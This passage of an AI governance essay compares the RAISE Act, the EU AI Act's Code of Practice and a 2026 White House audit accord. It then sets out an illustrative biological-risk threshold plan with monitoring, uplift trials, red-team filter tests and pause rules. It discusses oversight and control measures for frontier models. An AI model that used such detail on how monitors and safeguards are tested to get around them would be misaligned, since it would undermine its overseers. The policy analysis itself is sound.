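The penalties are small. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendment cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a company's first violation and $3 million for later ones. In the earlier example of late safeguards, the directors would keep their promise only if breaking it cost them more than $100 million, which is 100 times New York's maximum fine for a first violation.

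The EU's AI Act allows much larger fines. Providers of general-purpose models can be fined up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with revenue of $20 billion could owe up to $600 million. Under the Act as passed in 2024, the European Commission could impose these fines from August 2026. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they meet the Act's requirements. Its Safety and Security chapter covers the most capable models.

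A company that signs this chapter has to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that its model has not reached. It may go ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which draws mainly on the chapter, shows what else the company has to write down, including monitoring after release, independent external assessors, reports on each model, and who is responsible for each risk. The chapter is the most complete of the four instruments, but the company still decides where the dangerous level begins.

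The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is about who checks the company. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

- controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who does the same;
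- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

The accord set no dates at first. In December, the six companies agreed to form the team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for their technical controls by the end of the month. They also agreed to have minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies need only "aim" to have the board committees meet by 31 January, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

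Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no enforcement mechanism in the accord. Under the accord, the companies also write the standard that auditors would check them against. California requires companies to publish their thresholds, and the accord requires them to hire an auditor who could check those thresholds. The two requirements would be more useful together than either is alone if auditors tested companies against the frameworks they publish in California.

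### The biological branch with every part filled in

The primer's example of a model that coaches someone in making a biological weapon left several things to judgement, and so does the industry's shared threshold. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) describes a model as reaching that threshold when it significantly enables non-experts to create biological threats, compared with other resources they could use. Companies describe this help as "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and the Forum acknowledges that developers must still use their judgement.

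A plan needs to fix the comparison in advance, as well as the adjective. If the other resources include last year's AI models, each new model may add only a little, even if the latest one is very dangerous. The branch below therefore always compares people who have the model with people who have the internet but no AI. Its numbers are illustrative, and the probabilities come from the costs above.

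| Part | Content | How it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | No model may give a college-educated person without deep expertise, with $50,000 and six months, more than a 10% chance of an attack that kills or seriously injures over 50 people | Board and outside panel must both agree, after 90 days' public notice |
| Monitoring | Staff test every model, without its training to refuse, before employees use it. They monitor biological requests after release | Staff may add tests but need the panel's consent to drop one |
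| Review trigger | In a planning trial, people with the model score at least twice as high as people with only the internet | Staff set the value before each trial, and it expires after six months |
| Who decides | Five experts chosen by a public institute estimate the probability that the model has the capability | The institute replaces members on a fixed schedule |
| Default | Filters stay on unless the panel puts the probability below 2%. Nobody new gets access during a review | Same as the objective |
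| Safeguards | Skilled attackers must fail to get consistent help in 100 hours of trying | Staff choose and change the methods |
| Pause | If the probability is above 40% and the safeguards have failed, the company withdraws the model and stops training more capable ones | The board may overrule the panel only by publishing its reasons |
| Review date | Every six months, or within two weeks of reaching the review trigger | The company may hold reviews earlier but not later |

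The threshold of 50 people comes from California's definition. It is low for a biological weapon, but the primer includes no number, and a company that wanted a higher one would have to defend it publicly.

Anthropic's earlier results show how the branch would work. Claude Sonnet 3.7's score, 1.53 times that of the internet group, would not have triggered a review, but Claude Opus 4's, at 2.53 times, would have. If the panel then put the probability between 5% and 30%, the filters would stay on and the company could release the model once attackers had failed to get past them.

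A later model might produce a range from 30% to 60%, with the pause level in the middle. The plan also has to specify beforehand which figure in that range to use. The company should use the top for a cheap safeguard and might use the midpoint, here 45%, for a pause. It would then pause if the attackers had got through, and resume once new safeguards had passed the same test.

If a rival was already offering the same help without safeguards, the panel could shorten the pause, because the pause would prevent less harm. The company would not decide whether a rival was doing this. The filters would stay on, since they have little downside.

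The planning trial would probably need replacing first. The internet group scored 25%, so nobody can score more than four times as high, and a model close to that limit might be slightly dangerous or extremely dangerous. The trial also leaves out laboratory skill. Staff could switch to a harder test when the old value expired, but the panel would still be guessing at a probability. Its five experts could all be wrong in the same direction if they misunderstand what makes weapons hard to build.
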